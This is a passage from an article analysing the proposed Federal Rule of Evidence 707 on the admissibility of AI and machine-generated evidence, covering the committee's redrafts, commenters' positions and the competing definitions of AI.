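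Capra called it a common misconception that the rule would make AI evidence easier to admit. He argued that such evidence is now easier to admit than expert testimony, and that Rule 707 would add a hurdle. This is a good answer if parties are getting AI output admitted without experts. But if a judge today would insist on an expert, a lawyer might cite the words "without an expert witness" as an argument for not calling one. Critics therefore have more reason to fear the rule if they believe that the gap it is meant to fill doesn't exist.

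Grossman and Grimm do not discuss what happens after the judge admits the evidence. Under Rule 702, an expert who satisfies the judge must also face cross-examination in front of the jury. Rule 707 would let a party use an expert to satisfy the judge before trial and then show the jury only the machine's output. John Siffert, a New York lawyer on the committee, raised this problem in an article with two co-authors. In November 2025 the committee tentatively agreed to suggest warning jurors not to assume that output is reliable, or unreliable, just because a machine produced it.

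Jurors might learn where this particular software tends to go wrong from an expert under questioning, but not from a warning. Capra hoped that nobody would use the rule. He compared it to a "Go Back" road sign that would send parties back to Rule 702 and a live expert.

### What a certificate can prove

Rule 902(14) allows the same kind of written certificate as Rule 902(13), but for data copied from a device or file. Grossman and Grimm expect parties to use these certificates for AI output. They say that under Rule 707 the certificates would also have to meet Rule 702's requirements.

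A certificate would still authenticate the output, but the proponent would also have to prove that the output was reliable. The committee mentions only Rule 902(13) in the Note. Rule 902(14) would seldom matter here, because someone who certifies a copy of a phone's contents is vouching for the copy, which contains nothing like an expert opinion unless the phone did.

A recent drug-trafficking case, *United States v. Gogic*, shows how little a certificate may prove. Prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted from SkyECC, an encrypted phone network. Defence experts believed somebody had probably used AI to create the spreadsheets. The prosecution's certificate stated in general terms that the files came from a storage medium holding data the police had collected. The court held that this did nothing to establish the information's origins or reliability,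 and refused to admit the spreadsheets without more proof.

The Justice Department could fairly cite *Gogic* as a case in which the existing rules worked. Capra thought relying on such rulings was risky, because the court had used authentication rules to answer a question about reliability and had arguably made a legal error. Under the official commentary on Rule 902(13), an opponent can already object that certified output is unreliable. But if no expert testifies, no existing rule clearly requires the judge to decide whether the objection is right.

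This is the narrowest of the four arguments and probably the soundest, since it does not depend on how judges manage their cases or on a requirement missing from the text. But under the rule, a software company could still supply its own test results along with the certificate, and the judge might find them convincing. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that such documents often come from the company selling the product and cannot be cross-examined.

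### Supporters and opponents

The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule in a letter of 4 February 2026. Like Grossman and Grimm, it reasoned that AI output often serves the same function as expert testimony and should meet the same standard. It was also one of the few supporters satisfied with the scope of the published text.

Criminal defence lawyers disagreed about whether the proposed text would help. Owens urged the committee to adopt the rule, and the American Civil Liberties Union supported it but wanted the text to require an expert. NACDL asked the committee to pause and said any rule should come with new discovery obligations. All three were worried about unreliable software in criminal trials. The Justice Department suggested that the defence lawyers who supported the rule had misunderstood how it would work.

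The American Association for Justice also asked for a pause, though it accepted that courts might need a narrower rule on machine learning. It noted that both plaintiffs' lawyers and their usual opponents were unhappy with the draft, and thought this might be because most of the advice on it came from academics rather than people who try cases.

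## What should the rule cover, and what did the rulemakers change?

Grossman and Grimm shared one worry with critics, that the rule's scope was unclear. The published version of Rule 707 defines neither "machine-generated" nor "simple scientific instruments", so they accepted that courts might apply it to technology everyone already trusts.

Every opponent of the rule and some of its supporters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, according to Capra's memo in the May 2026 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. Lawyers feared that the rule would cover faxes, emails, trucking logs and their own comment letters. Capra answered that it would apply only to output that would be expert testimony if it came from a witness, and that reading an email aloud takes no expertise. He wrote that the text could have said just "evidence" without changing the rule's scope.

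He was right about the emails, but some cases are harder. At the May meeting, according to the minutes attached to Furman's report, Nicole Owens and Andrea Roth discussed Cellebrite, software that police use to copy the contents of phones. An exact copy may need no expert. But if investigators use software to work out from the messages who the owner's key contacts were, the software is doing work that an analyst would otherwise do. The rule could therefore cover some uses of Cellebrite and not others.

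Capra gave up the term anyway, citing "the politics of rulemaking". He thought a narrower word at the start would at least reassure careless readers. He also dropped the exemption for simple scientific instruments, which almost nobody had liked. The Marsh Law Firm gave the best reason for this when it commented that the question is "whether the device measures or infers", however simple the device is.

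### The letter's two remedies

Grossman and Grimm's first suggestion was a definition modelled on Maryland Rule 2-504.3, which that state's highest court adopted in 1998 for computer-generated evidence. The definition has two branches. One covers a computer's depiction of an event or thing, such as an animation of a car crash. The other covers a conclusion "formulated by a computer program or model". A list of exclusions follows:

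- photographs, if the only reason to include them is that the camera contains a computer;
- documents typed on a word processor;
- business and similar records that are admissible anyway;
- summaries of other evidence;
- spreadsheets that merely present data taken directly from records.

Grossman and Grimm did not want the committee to copy all of this. The exclusions are the useful part, because they would have made it clear to the worried lawyers that the rule did not cover their documents. The definition is still very broad, since almost any program can produce a conclusion. The committee had also rejected the term "computer-generated" in November 2025, two months before the letter, because it would not have made the scope clearer. Capra did not mention the Maryland rule when he summarised their letter.

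Their second suggestion was to replace "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", which they thought would best avoid confusion. They saw "no need to agonize" over what AI means, because the committee could refer in the Note to one of the many existing definitions.

### Revised Rule 707, part by part

In May 2026 the members considered three redrafts, all limited to artificial intelligence. The first would always require the proponent to use an expert to prove reliability to the judge. The third also required an expert at trial, which would have made Rule 707 a roundabout way of applying Rule 702. Capra also thought that if the rule merely required an expert at trial, a qualified person could testify only to pushing the button and getting a report, so he wrote the third version to require an expert whom the other side could cross-examine.

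The members preferred the second redraft, which Furman included in his report. It has five parts.

Part (a) applies the reliability test to "a product of artificial intelligence" that a party offers without an expert witness and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. The test still consists of Rule 702's four elements, but the redraft spells them out instead of citing them and omits the awkward references to an expert's knowledge and opinion.

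The words "more likely than not" are still missing. But at the same meeting, the committee voted unanimously to seek publication of an amendment to Rule 104(a) that would make a preponderance of the evidence the default standard for admissibility. If that amendment becomes law, the omission will matter much less.

Under part (b), the proponent "ordinarily" has to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in "exceptional circumstances" the judge may rely on other proof. Many commenters had wanted to require an expert in every case. Capra thought that idea had much merit but worried that it would become outdated as people found other ways to show that AI is reliable. One commenter, Jeffrey Fazio, told the committee that a platform he was developing could already meet Rule 702's standards without a human sponsor. Capra noted Fazio's personal interest and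 doubted that such technology existed yet.

The Note lists "convincing validation tests" and objective studies showing a low error rate as examples of other proof. But when nobody can explain a system's results, the drafters expect the proponent to show "through an expert" how the system was trained and how rarely it errs. This makes the exception rather small, because parties with such systems have the most reason to rely on test results alone.

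The expert might never appear in court. Roth assumed that the drafters chose the word "provide" deliberately, so that an affidavit could be enough, as it sometimes is in Daubert hearings now. The jury might still see only the machine's output. For that situation, the drafters kept the suggested warning to jurors not to assume that the output is reliable, but removed the part about not assuming it is unreliable.

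Under part (c), the evidence is admissible only if the proponent gives the other side "reasonable notice", early enough for a fair chance to respond. Capra borrowed this standard from Rules 404(b) and 807 and preferred it to a fixed deadline, since a complicated AI report may take longer to answer. Roth wanted an exception for good cause, because a party may not know before trial that it will need an expert. The redraft does not address trade secrets, which the committee has repeatedly left to the committees on civil and criminal procedure.

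Part (d) exempts facts that a judge may judicially notice. It replaces the old exemption for simple instruments, as the American Civil Liberties Union had suggested. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department called judicial notice too subjective to protect accepted technology. When Capra asked whether she would prefer no exemption at all, she said she would prefer no Rule 707. Roth expected judges to disagree at first about which technologies qualify and then reach agreement.

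The text of part (d) is narrower than the Note. The text exempts facts, such as the distance between two towns on Google Maps, while the Note exempts any output if the reliability of the process is open to judicial notice. For example, a judge might take judicial notice that a certain breath-testing device works, even though no judge could do so for the fact that a particular driver was drunk.

Part (e) defines artificial intelligence as a "machine-based system" that can, for objectives that humans have set, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Capra took this definition from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The drafters add in the Note that judges should consider Congress's fuller description, in which such systems perceive an environment, turn their perceptions into models, and use those models to arrive at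 options.

### Three outputs under three definitions

Three examples show how much depends on the definition. In each, a party offers the output without an expert.

| Output | Published Rule 707 | Maryland definition | 2020 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breath-alcohol reading | Probably, unless the device is a "simple scientific instrument" | Yes, as a program's conclusion | Probably not, because it is closer to a measurement |
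| Spreadsheet total | No, because adding up takes no expertise | Probably not, if the figures come straight from records | No, because a sum predicts and decides nothing |
| Facial-recognition match | Yes | Yes, as a program's conclusion | Yes, as a prediction that two images show one person |

The facial-recognition match, the committee's standard example, is easy to classify. The spreadsheet is too, unless it has a column that projects the next five years' profits. A witness who offered that forecast would normally be an economist. The projection could fall within all three definitions, and probably should.

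The breath test is the difficult case. The device measures the alcohol in a breath sample, and software converts the measurement into a blood-alcohol figure. A witness who worked out that figure herself would be giving expert testimony. Roth told the committee that blood-alcohol software had always needed a Daubert analysis when an expert relied on it, and she feared that the term "artificial intelligence" would exclude such software from the rule. Under the 2020 definition she is probably right, because the device estimates a quantity rather than recommending or deciding anything. A defence lawyer could reply that the figure is an inference from data, and that the Act's fuller description mentions "model inference". Roth accepted that the answer depended less on the term than on how the rule defined it.

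The redraft might also not cover Capra's newest example of the gap, *United States v. Gafford*, the AirTag case. Capra wrote that the woman's evidence was good enough only under the low standard for authentication. An AirTag reports its location, and if that is not a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, the redraft would not change how courts treat evidence like hers.

The clause about Rule 702 already keeps emails and spreadsheet totals out of the rule, so a narrower opening term only reassures people about those. Its main practical effect is to exclude other evidence that the clause would have left covered. Capra noted an argument that covering too little is better than covering too much. That may be right for a first attempt, but it disadvantages a driver whose breath test was wrong.

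Grossman and Grimm were right that definitions of AI are easy to find, but choosing one is harder. Capra also considered a shorter definition, software that does what was "previously thought to require human cognition", and found it nearly meaningless. Read literally, it would cover adding up a column of figures. Jonathan Redgrave and two co-authors proposed a definition limited to systems that cannot be cross-examined. Roth pointed out that this would exclude the many AI systems that can answer questions. Shapiro said that the 2020 definition differed from the one her department used, and that many tools combine AI with other technology. The committee members wanted advice from technical experts on the definition.

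### How close is the redraft to the letter?

The redraft follows the letter on two main points, the term "artificial intelligence" and the use of Rule 702's test, but goes further on others. Grossman and Grimm would have left the definition to the Note and trusted judges to order early disclosure, but the redraft puts the definition in the rule's text and requires notice. Part (b) does much more than the published text to stop parties from relying on unqualified witnesses.

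There is little evidence that the letter caused any of this. Capra wrote in his memo that some committee members had become interested in the term "artificial intelligence" after the public hearings, and added that "Grimm and Grossman agree" such a rule would be workable. He cited them as support for an idea he attributed to the members. The minutes of the May discussion mention neither of them. So many people had complained about "machine-generated" that the committee would probably have replaced it without their letter.

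The new Note also includes wording from other commenters. Robert Thies, a lawyer, had suggested looking at what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and the drafters added this almost word for word. They also added to the list two questions Roth had asked for, on whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system and whether the other side has learned enough about how it works. The Center for AI and Digital Policy had proposed limiting the rule with a definition nearly identical to the one in part (e), though Capra credited only the Act.

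Grossman and Grimm's earlier work is more visible than their letter. Capra defended the link to Rule 702 by quoting a long passage from their 2021 article with Gordon Cormack on how the Daubert questions suit AI. The passage was about authenticating AI evidence, but Capra inserted the words "established as admissible" in square brackets near the end, which made it an argument for Rule 707.

### What is left for Rule 901(b)(9)

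That small edit reflects a larger choice about which rules should govern reliability. The drafters write in the new Note that evidence that meets Rule 702 or Rule 707 "automatically satisfies" Rule 901(b)(9), the example of authentication that Grossman and Grimm had wanted to amend, because authentication has a lower standard of proof. They add that satisfying Rule 901(b)(9) is not enough for admissibility.

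Grossman and Grimm's amendment would add almost nothing for a facial-recognition match, because a judge applying Rule 707 would already ask about the software and its training data, and would require stronger proof than the amendment does.

The amendment could still matter for output that neither Rule 702 nor Rule 707 covers. An earlier version of the Note stated that the two rules would regulate all questions about the reliability of machine-generated evidence, but the redraft drops that sentence and deals only with AI. If a breath-alcohol reading falls outside the 2020 definition, a police officer who offers it without an expert may have to satisfy only example (9). In that case, "valid and reliable" would be a better test than "accurate", though it would still be optional and have the lower standard of proof.

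Capra doubts that example (9) belongs among the authentication rules, and he cited the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried, who sees a strong case that it does not. Thomas Allman had suggested strengthening the example, instead of adopting Rule 707, by requiring proof of how the AI reached its conclusion. Capra objected that the standard of proof would still be too low. The same objection applies to Grossman and Grimm's amendment if it is adopted without Rule 707, although they have never offered it as a substitute. In January 2026 they still hoped that the committee would consider a separate rule on authenticating acknowledged AI-generated evidence.

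### After the May 2026 meeting

In May the committee recommended neither adopting Rule 707 nor publishing the redraft. The members agreed that the changes were substantial enough to require another round of public comment, but they did not want to begin one yet. Capra had mixed feelings about a new round. He expected some people who had misunderstood the first draft to comment on the second, but he also thought earlier comments had improved the rule and another year of AI development might bring new commenters.

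Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee, suggested that specialists examine the text first. Furman had proposed a small conference on deepfakes, set for 15 October 2026, and the members unanimously agreed to add Revised Rule 707 to it. Capra planned one panel of AI experts and another of criminal and civil trial lawyers, with the committee discussing their advice in the afternoon. The members wanted to hear how a party might prove that AI output is reliable and how to define AI. Capra hoped to eventually publish Rule 707 and the deepfake rule together.

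The committee did not publish the redraft in the summer of 2026, so on the usual timetable the rule cannot take effect before December 2029, a year later than it otherwise could have.

The committee kept the idea behind the federal proposal and redrafted the August 2025 wording, but some observers already regard the proposal as finished. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), posted on the day set for the conference, gives the abstract of a forthcoming article by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University. Bellin writes that the proposal "did not survive its public comment period", which is a fair description of the August 2025 wording only.

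Bellin agrees with Grossman and Grimm that the rules leave a gap. No rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. He would fill the gap by expanding the definition of hearsay, so that courts would treat an AI system's statements to a witness much like another person's. Some AI statements would still be admissible, as some human hearsay is. This would avoid applying Rule 702 to machines, which it fits awkwardly, but courts would still have to decide which machines count as AI.

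By early November 2026, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The article reported three obstacles, which were the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking compared with the technology, and the question of how to define AI.
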